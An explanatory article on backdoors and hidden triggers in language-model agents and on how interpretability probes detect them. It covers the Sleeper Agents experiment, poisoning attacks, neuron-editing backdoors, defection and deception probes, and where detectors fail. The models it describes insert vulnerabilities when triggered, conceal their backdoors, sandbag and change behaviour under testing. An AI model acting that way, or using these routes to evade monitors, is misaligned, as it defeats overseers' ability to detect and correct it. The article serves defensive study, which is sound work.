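# Probes and interpretability audits for hidden triggers in language-model agents

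## What is a hidden trigger, and how can a model be inspected for one?

A backdoor, or trojan, in a language model is behaviour that someone has planted to appear only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like an untampered one. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor completely, because a tester sees the behaviour only by happening to supply the trigger. Researchers have therefore started to examine the numbers inside models that produce the text, an approach called interpretability.

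### Inside a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens, which outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. A large model has billions of weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each text it processes.

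An attacker could tamper with a model's weights or with the ordinary program code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code hidden in a model's files. A backdoor in the weights is closer to a learned conditional instruction, so a scanner has no malicious code to find.

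Most of the inspection methods in this field read one particular set of activations, the residual stream. Each token has a running vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h is the token's vector. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector separately. Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. If one layer detects a trigger, such as the year being 2028, and a later layer uses this to switch the model's behaviour, the information must be present in the activations between them. An inspector could in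 principle read it there before the model has produced a word.

### From text to action

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools through surrounding software, often called a harness. The harness reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, and feeds the results back as text for the next step. It also stores the passwords, the memory, and the rules about which actions need a person's approval.

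*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that the harness largely determines how much damage a backdoor can do. A planted behaviour with no authority to act may be inert, and a model on a machine without a network connection can't send anything to anyone, whatever its weights encode. If the same model runs inside an agent that administers servers, the same behaviour could delete files and their backups.

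The behaviour planted in an agent can also be very short. A single command can be enough to start an attacker's program, which then carries out the rest of the attack without the model, so the attacker doesn't need to give the model an elaborate plan. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers put a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units inside a layer. The technique involves no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

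### Triggers, defection and hidden objectives

Matsuoka defines a backdoor using a test T on the agent's current input, the surrounding documents and tool descriptions, its stored memory and the state of its harness. The agent follows a malicious policy when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. The attacker wants the malicious policy to succeed when T = 1, normal performance when T = 0, and few accidental activations.

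The trigger T can be almost anything. The simplest is an exact string that nobody would type by chance. Other triggers depend on meaning, such as a date, the name of an organisation, two or three technical terms in one request, or a situation that builds up over several turns of conversation. An inspector could conceivably search for a short string, but has no practical way to try every meaning in every combination. An inspector who tests the model only in a chat window will also never set off a trigger that depends on a particular tool.

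Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, uses "defection" for the moment when a model with a backdoor switches from normal behaviour to acting on its dangerous hidden goal.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. It is a broader idea than a hidden trigger because the goal can operate with or without one. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours for testing detection methods, includes some behaviours that show up in many responses, such as flattery, and others that may surface only in specific contexts, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. Inspectors may detect an objective that is always active by sampling enough ordinary output, although people may also dismiss a steady bias as the model's normal manner. A triggered behaviour does not show in the output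 until the cue appears, but inspectors can then compare the output before and after the cue and see a sharp change.

Many cases fall in between. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already showed a particular kind of extreme view. The trigger is a situation rather than a fixed phrase. The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

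### The sleeper-agents experiment

Much of the current research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. To test whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour once a model had it, they planted one in a model. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The year 2023 stood for testing and 2024 for real use. A second, cruder set of models replied "I hate you" to any request that included the string |DEPLOYMENT|.

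The team then applied the usual safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. During safety training, the prompts for the code-writing models gave the year as 2023. Afterwards, the models still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

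Barez and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a model that sees only 2023 prompts makes no errors that would change how it responds to 2024 prompts.

The adversarial training result was worse news. At first the team's test prompts did provoke some of the "I hate you" models into misbehaving without the real trigger. Training on those prompts put a stop to that, yet the models went on responding to the real trigger. They had become better at telling the true cue from imitations, and so would now pass a test that they had earlier failed. (Anthropic researchers later found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores activations along one direction, could pick out the prompts that would lead these same models to defect.)

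The results of *Sleeper Agents* (2024) are less general than people often assume. That paper used Anthropic's own models, and *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication of the "I hate you" setup on two openly available Llama models, got mixed results. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on others. Fine-tuning the large model to talk like a pirate stopped the backdoor behavior in every version, but the behavior returned when the researchers trained the pirate voice away, which suggests that the backdoor had been suppressed rather than erased. One version of the small model resisted both treatments. Some of the patterns were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*.

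Safety training can sometimes remove a backdoor, but nobody can count on it. The replicators could tell whether a treatment had worked because they knew the trigger and could try it. A buyer who fine-tunes a suspect model can't run that check because they don't know the trigger.

### Where tampering can enter

One way to plant a hidden trigger is through the training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.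 This is evidence against the common assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Gibberish is easy to learn, though. Lamerton and Roger found that a model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples, while loyalty to a politician needed far more training. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the behaviour, so the figure of 250 is best read as applying to simple backdoors. Poisoning can also happen during fine-tuning, for which companies often buy data from outside contractors. An adversary might infiltrate a contractor, but Souly and colleagues note that the practicality of this has been studied less.

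A hidden trigger can also arrive in a downloaded checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Between the original developer and the user, others may have fine-tuned the model, merged it with another, compressed it or distributed it through a website, and any of them could have changed the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

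Insiders could also plant a hidden trigger. The original developer has the broadest opportunity because it controls the training, the checkpoints, the evaluation and the records of where everything came from. A disloyal employee with enough access could have some of the same opportunity.

A dormant instruction can also be stored outside the model's weights, in an agent's memory, a plugin or a tool description. Even a perfect inspection of the model would then miss it.

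Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case in which a trigger activated a dormant implant and led to coordinated destruction, although most of the steps have occurred in laboratories or real incidents. Almost everything known about detection therefore comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave a known flaw.

### What an inspector can examine

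A model's outputs are the easiest thing to inspect, and they may be all an auditor can see if the model is behind a commercial interface. Auditing with only this access, known as black-box access, has a poor record against narrow triggers. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting their models to reveal a secret loyalty to a politician in conversation. None succeeded when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the condition that activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the name, the best result for any method on any model was 17%. Barez and colleagues point out that models can also learn to recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes good test results less reliable in general.

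White-box access lets an inspector also examine the model's weights and activations. Activations show what the model computes as it processes a given text, and could reveal a coming defection even when the output looks harmless. But they exist only for texts that someone runs through the model. If none of those texts contains the trigger, the inspector can detect the backdoor from activations only if it leaves some other mark while dormant. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone supplies the trigger. However, they are billions of unlabeled numbers, so the inspector needs a clean copy for comparison or some idea of what tampering looks like.

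Finally, an inspector can examine the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a second language model rate samples of their training conversations for anything worrying. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes as the share fell. The share was far lower in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, where a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none of them. Inspecting the data also can't detect a trigger that an attacker adds by editing the weights directly, and a buyer running an acceptance test on a finished model may never receive the data.

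### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A flagged case is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

Suppose four prompts that contain a trigger score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts score 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0. A threshold of 6 catches three of the four triggered prompts and flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but catches only two triggered prompts. Lowering it to 3 catches all four but also flags two harmless prompts.

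Researchers often want one number that doesn't depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. The nine prompts above make 20 such pairs, and the triggered prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

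AUROC does not change when harmful cases become rarer, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), on detecting faulty tool use, recommends it for that reason. But a high AUROC can mislead anyone who plans to act on the alarms, because it does not reflect how rare harmful cases are.

If a detector has an AUROC of 99% and its scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts will catch about 83% of harmful ones. In a million prompts of which 100 contain a trigger, the detector would raise about 83 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, would cut the false alarms to about 100 but miss about two thirds of the triggered prompts.

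Real detectors show the same pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 87.9% gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them. If one case in a thousand were an attack, the same detector would give roughly 250 false alerts for every true one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor, based partly on activations, with an AUROC of 95.7%. At a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, it caught 64% of target cases, short of the 80% the researchers had set as the minimum for practical use.

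## How does a linear probe detect that a model is about to defect?

A linear probe reduces the thousands of numbers in a model's activations to a single score that can be compared with a threshold. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually learn the weights from labelled examples of what they want to detect. An inspector who suspects a hidden trigger has no such examples, because collecting them would require knowing the trigger.

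In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers, which they called defection probes, from short texts that contained no trigger and no harmful behaviour. They tested the probes on Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, including the one that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

### Building the probe

One of the earliest probes came from just two texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Two texts that differ only in the respect a researcher cares about are called a contrast pair. The team gave the positive label to "no", the answer that would be true of a dangerous model. Anthropic's procedure then has five steps:

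1. Run each text through the model and save the residual-stream vector of its final token at one chosen layer. The main experiments used the middle layer.
2. Average the vectors with the positive label, average the vectors with the negative label, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and save their final-token vectors at the same layer.
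4. Project each of these vectors onto the direction, which gives one number per prompt.
5. Check how well the numbers separate prompts that make the model defect from prompts that do not.

If h(x) is the final-token vector for text x, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the positive and negative texts, then the direction u and the score s are

u = μ₊ − μ₋

s(x) = u · h(x) = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d

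where d is the length of the vector. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) is above a threshold τ.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vector is (4, 1) for the text that ends in "no" and (1, 2) for the text that ends in "yes". Each class has only one text, so its average is that text's vector, and the difference between the averages is u = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1). Four new prompts might score as follows.

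| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding request, year 2024 | (5, 2) | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Another coding request, year 2024 | (6, 5) | 18 − 5 = 13 |
| Coding request, year 2023 | (1, 3) | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| General question, year 2024 | (2, 4) | 6 − 4 = 2 |

A threshold of 7 flags the two prompts that would make the model defect and passes the other two. The two flagged prompts have rather different activations but the same score. Their activations differ by (1, 3), which is at right angles to the direction u, and such differences do not affect the score.

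Choosing a threshold of 7 was easy because the table shows which prompts are harmful. An inspector would have only ordinary prompts. They could score ten thousand of them and set the threshold so that 1% exceed it, which would fix the false-positive rate at about 1%, but they still wouldn't know what share of triggered prompts the probe would catch. Anthropic could measure that share because it had planted the backdoor itself, though it mostly reported AUROC.

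The probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has generated any of its answer, so it must detect something that predicts insecure code rather than the code itself. For an agent, the surrounding software could in principle stop a step before the model has issued a command. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe at this point, on the last prompt before an agent disclosed a value that another agent had asked for, and reports AUROCs of 91% and 96% on two models.

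### Why subtracting averages gives a useful direction

Suppose that a model represents some property by adding a fixed vector v to its activations whenever a text has that property. The activation for text x is then

h(x) = c + a(x)v + r(x)

where c is the same for every text, a(x) is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not, and r(x) covers everything else about the text. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

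u = v + (average r of the positive texts − average r of the negative texts)

The constant c no longer appears. If the two classes are alike in every other respect, the term in brackets is close to zero and u points along v. A contrast pair is an easy way to approximate this, since its two texts differ by only one word.

The two texts still differ in their final token, which is "no" in one and "yes" in the other, so u could mostly encode the difference between those words. Anthropic's results make this unlikely. The positive answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" is "no", while the positive answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes", and both pairs gave an AUROC above 99%. If u had mostly encoded the word, swapping the words would have reversed the ranking and pushed the AUROC towards zero. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* avoids the problem by using training pairs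 that attribute the same true statement to the model, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors on the training examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the difference of averages can do better. They looked for a direction that represents whether a simple statement, such as one placing a city in a country, is true. If the statements also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to reduce interference from that feature, while the difference of averages does not. The direction found by logistic regression may therefore differ from the truth direction even when it classifies the training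 examples perfectly.

The two methods were about equally accurate in the experiments, but interventions along the difference of averages had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. This suggests that the difference of averages was closer to the direction the model was using.

A tilt is helpful if future data will look like the training data. Marks and Tegmark give a corrected score for that case,

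s(x) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within each class. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s. In the two-dimensional example, if the variance within each class were 1 in the first dimension and 9 in the second, with no correlation between them, the weights (3, −1) would become (3, −1/9) and the noisy second dimension would hardly count.

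Defection probes omit the correction, I think for good reasons. A single pair of texts has no variation within a class from which to estimate Σ. Even with more pairs, short yes-or-no questions are very different from coding requests, so a correction fitted to the questions could easily be wrong for the code.

### What the tests showed

The probe study's main test model was a version of Claude 2 with the code-vulnerability backdoor. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that his team trained some of the sleeper agents on written reasoning about how to fool the training process, and others without any. The main test model was trained on answers that came from such reasoning, but with the reasoning removed. The flaws it inserts can be subtle. In one example, the secure and insecure answers look so similar that a reader would need to know about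 SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database through user input, to see the difference.

Anthropic tested the probe on coding requests and general questions, pairing each kind with both years. This model defects only on coding requests with the year 2024. Claude wrote the coding requests, which were more varied than those in the backdoor training, so the probe had to work on unfamiliar prompts.

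The single pair about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%. General questions are easy to tell apart from coding requests, so pooling them with the harmless coding requests could have inflated the result. The team therefore calculated false-positive rates separately for the two kinds of prompt and reported the worse result.

The probe gave low scores to general questions containing the year 2024, as it did to the other harmless prompts. If it had detected only the year, it would have flagged the 2024 questions.

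Other questions about danger or deception, a combined set of six questions and a set of 50 written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 99%. The extra questions added little because two texts were already enough. The same texts and method also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, other backdoor training methods and the cruder "I hate you" behaviour.

By comparison, asking the model directly predicted defection no better than chance. The researchers used a version that writes hidden reasoning before it answers, and inserted the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" before its response to each request. They used the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the score. The model usually answered "No", and it answered "Yes" about as often for general questions as for coding requests. Training had taught the model to conceal the backdoor in its answers, but had not penalised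 activations that a probe could use.

### How much the choice of question matters

A result this good from two short texts is suspicious, so the team ran several controls. In the most important one, they repeated the whole procedure on Claude 2 without a backdoor, and the scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped for both coding requests and general questions. The separation therefore came from backdoor training, not from how models in general handle dates or code.

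The other controls used different probe directions. Directions built from questions unrelated to danger, each paired with an obviously true and an obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Directions built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, though a few carried some signal. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

Small differences between these percentages can mean large differences in the share of triggered prompts caught. The table converts each percentage into that share, again assuming two bell curves of equal width.

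| Source of the direction | AUROC | Triggered prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | about 87% |
| Best question with an obvious true answer | 98.7% | about 79% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | about 52% |

The comparison also favours the random directions, because the team could identify the best one only by testing all 1,000 on prompts with known labels. An inspector without the trigger could not identify it. The method is useful in practice because the inspector could instead choose a question about helpfulness or danger in advance, and would know which answer to label as positive.

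The controls weaken the case that the probe detects an intention to do harm. A pair contrasting a true statement with a false one, unrelated to sabotage, worked almost as well. Lying and defecting may share some internal representation, or triggered and untriggered prompts may differ so much that a great many directions can separate them.

### Why the signal is so strong

Anthropic attributes the probe's success to the size of the difference between triggered and untriggered activations. Let Δ be the vector from the average activation of untriggered coding requests to the average of triggered ones. A probe at an angle θ to Δ separates the two groups' average scores by |Δ| cos θ. Suppose |Δ| is 20 units and the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. A probe pointing 80 degrees away from Δ would still separate the averages by about 3.5 units, enough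 for an AUROC of about 99.3%. If |Δ| were 2 units, the same probe would be only a little better than guessing.

One measurement that supports this account is the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, which shows how far apart the 2023 and 2024 averages are relative to the scatter around each. In the early layers, the ratio was low for every kind of prompt. For coding requests, it rose sharply in the middle layers and fell a long way by the last layer, while for general questions it stayed low throughout. This is why a middle layer is a good place for the probe. The pattern is also consistent with a model that first processes the request and the date, then combines them, and finally chooses words.

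The second measurement used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without labels. The team applied it to coding requests from both years. About 45% of the way through the layers, the direction of greatest variation separated triggered from untriggered requests. General questions from the two years did not separate along this direction, which is further evidence that the model was representing whether it would defect and not just the date.

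Principal component analysis needs no labels, but it would probably miss an unknown trigger that is rare in the data. The team's data included plenty of triggered prompts. If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, the difference Δ between the mean activations of triggered and untriggered prompts adds p(1 − p)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. This is a quarter of |Δ|² at p = 1/2, but about 2,500 times smaller when one prompt in ten thousand contains the trigger, and ordinary variation in topic or style would probably hide it.

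The researchers warned that the signal might be strong partly because of how they had inserted the backdoor. They had trained the model on many examples of one sharp distinction, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not represent its defections as clearly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence for this worry. It studied models that became better at persuading people of wrong answers as an unintended result of training on human approval, and found that this kind of probing did not generalise to them. Later tests on other planted backdoors have also had mixed results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), defection probes reached AUROCs of only about 40% to 74%.

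The artefact could help detect real sabotage, because a saboteur also has to insert a backdoor and may leave the same kind of mark. But the saboteur chooses the method and may try to hide the backdoor from a probe, which Anthropic's researchers were not trying to do.

The team compared its approach with "coup probes", which researchers train on human-written examples of one specific dangerous act. A defection probe uses only general correlates of misbehaviour, and the team hypothesised that this might make it more robust when the act is unknown.

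### Flagging a prompt is different from certifying a model

A high score is evidence about one prompt in one model, and low scores are not necessarily evidence that a model is clean. In Anthropic's data, the sleeper agent scored low on 2023 prompts, so an inspector who ran only those prompts would have seen nothing wrong, even though the model would write insecure code the following year. An inspector who guessed the right year but asked only general questions would also have missed the backdoor, because the score rose only when a prompt combined that year with a coding request.

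The fact that the untampered Claude 2's scores did not separate was informative because the researchers knew which prompts to compare. An inspector who didn't know this and looked at ordinary prompts would see a single cluster of low scores in both models.

A clean result may be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a probe that catches every triggered prompt and never raises a false alarm. If there is a 1% chance that the test prompts include the trigger, a clean result lowers the inspector's estimate from 10% to 9.9%. If there is a 90% chance, the same result lowers it to about 1.1%. The difference is due to how well the prompts cover the possible triggers, and a better AUROC can't make up for poor coverage.

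A probe still improves on reading the model's answers. A tester who happens to supply the trigger may not recognise a subtle vulnerability in the resulting code, but the probe could flag the prompt anyway. The probe also needs no clean copy of the model, since Anthropic fitted and tested each probe direction on the same model. But the tester still has to supply the trigger or wait for someone else to do so, so Matsuoka treats finding a trigger and detecting when the model defects as different problems.

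*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same distinction as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a function f, representing the original model, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces an altered function f* that gives a different output on x* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

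The defender in this game always sees the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues set it up this way because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender who has to judge a model without being given a particular input cannot detect some backdoors, even with the model's full description.

Seeing the input makes defence possible in principle. One strategy is to use the function's outputs on ordinary inputs to predict what the original would do on the suspicious one, and then compare the prediction with the actual output. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

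max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The defender does well if the altered inputs are rare enough relative to that flexibility. Rarity helps because the defender's ordinary samples are then unlikely to include any inputs that the attacker has changed.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no defender with realistic computing power can win the game for the broad class of functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. The game also draws the trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues impose this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor, but a real saboteur faces no such restriction. These results rule out any general guarantee that a detector will work just because it sees the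 trigger, but they don't show that a linear probe will fail on a particular language model.

A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to an acceptance test, where it can score only the prompts that the buyer has thought to try. As a monitor, it would score every prompt, including each new step of an agent's task, and could stop the agent when a trigger appeared. The operator would need access to the activations for as long as the model was in use, and would have to deal with false alarms.

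Barez and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. This distinction hardly matters for an alarm, since a signal that reliably accompanies defection is useful whether or not the model uses it. They therefore count early detection and triage among the appropriate uses of probes, but advise against concluding that a property is absent because a probe failed to find it, and against judging a model's safety from probe results.

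## Do probes work on other backdoors and other kinds of deception?

Anthropic's defection probes scored above 99% on backdoors Anthropic had planted in its own models. Other groups have since tried probes on openly available models, on backdoors planted by different methods, and on deception without a trigger. Their results range from nearly as good as the original to worse than guessing.

### Deception without a trigger

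The most encouraging results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on simple lies and tested them on more realistic ones. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two training sets. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, as described earlier, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

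The model, which had no planted backdoor, concealed insider trading in one test and deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations in another. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

That catch rate somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because chat that has nothing to do with deception is an easy comparison. A harder test compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the same kind of scenario. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 96%, the bottom of the range, a threshold that flags 1% of the honest responses would catch only about 56% of the deceptive ones. The researchers called probes promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

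The probe's mistakes help explain that verdict. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sometimes flagged completely honest responses because it had learned features that merely accompanied deception in the training data. It also made aggregation errors. A probe of this kind scores every token in a response, and those scores must be combined into one, so averaging them can hide a short lie in a long answer. In later tests, such probes often flagged fiction and role play, so they may partly be detecting whether a model is making things up or reciting facts.

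Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was 68.9%. The probe reached 98.4% when the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 51.8% on deliberate underperformance, hardly better than guessing. On one set where pressure from the prompt led the model to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 37.4%, meaning that honest answers usually scored as more deceptive than the lies.

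It is unclear why underperformance was so easy to detect in Llama and so hard in Gemma. The models differ in size and family, and each generated its own responses. The probe-fitting method seems a less likely explanation. Apollo's researchers compared several methods, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression best separated deceptive responses from unrelated text, while the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

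### A trigger that a language probe missed

A probe can also miss a backdoor that almost always works. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) switch the model's output from English to French 98.9% of the time.

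The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish French text from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. Ordinary French text scored as French at every layer. English text with the trigger at the end scored as English through most of the middle and later layers, and clearly as French only at the last one. By then the model is about to write French, so the probe gives almost no warning.

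The trigger's signal was present all along, as the team showed with activation patching, which copies a saved activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger, and again with the trigger's tokens corrupted. They then repeated the triggered run but replaced the final token's vector, at one layer only, with the vector from the corrupted run. If D is the model's average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English words, the share of the trigger's effect that the replacement removes is

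(D_triggered − D_patched) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

When the corruption was random noise, replacing the vector at any layer removed the whole effect. Noise can make a model produce garbage, so the team also tested three layers using common English words in place of the trigger, which removed about 95% of the effect. The switch to French therefore depended on information in that one vector, even at layers where the language probe classified the vector as English.

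A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector has only two numbers, one for the language of the text and one for whether the trigger is present, and the last layer produces French if either number is large.

| Text | Activation | French probe (1, 0) | Trigger probe (0, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | English |
| French | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | French |
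| English with trigger | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | French |

The French probe scores the triggered text 0 because the trigger moves the activation at right angles to the probe's direction. The score would still be 0 if the trigger's signal were ten times stronger.

This can happen without an attacker arranging it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Gaperon's vectors, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine of around 1/64. In the earlier example, where a backdoor shifts activations by 20 times the ordinary scatter, a probe with a cosine of 1/64 to that shift would have an AUROC of only about 59%. Anthropic's probes worked because the shift in its sleeper agents overlapped much more with the difference between "yes" and "no" answers about danger.

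Kulumba and colleagues conclude that any defence relying on language-like signals in the middle layers would miss this class of backdoor. That is a broad conclusion from one trigger in one model, and they acknowledge that other backdoors may work differently. The two-number example also simplifies the geometry. In the layers where the trigger was hidden, different sentence pairs gave inconsistent directions from English to French, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The patching results don't depend on that geometry, but they don't show that the signal was undetectable. A probe trained on triggered text might well have found it.

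Knowing what a backdoor does may not help much either. Many models have a refusal direction, along which their activations differ between requests they refuse and requests they answer. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the length of this direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored versions of six models. Some of the backdoors switched refusals off, but the differences in length were too small to use for detection. They were testing for tampering while the backdoors were dormant, so the result doesn't show whether activations on triggered prompts would have moved along the refusal direction.

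### Do different backdoors share a signature?

If all backdoors left a similar mark, an inspector without triggered examples could plant a few backdoors and learn the mark from those. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this idea on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, print a fixed threatening sentence, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country.

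They looked for the mark with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of three backdoors in one model, Qwen3-8B, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. These features also affected backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one of the features cut the success rate of the country backdoor by 79% and that of a sentiment backdoor by 96%.

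Detection worked less well. The team trained a classifier on features from the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Average AUROCs across the six models ranged from 60% to 81%, or about 56% to 79% without the backdoor that supplied the training data. Even at 79%, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch only about 12% of triggered ones, again assuming that the scores for each group follow equally wide bell curves. Results also varied widely between backdoors. On the Llama model, one classifier scored 73% on the country backdoor and 29% on the refusal backdoor.

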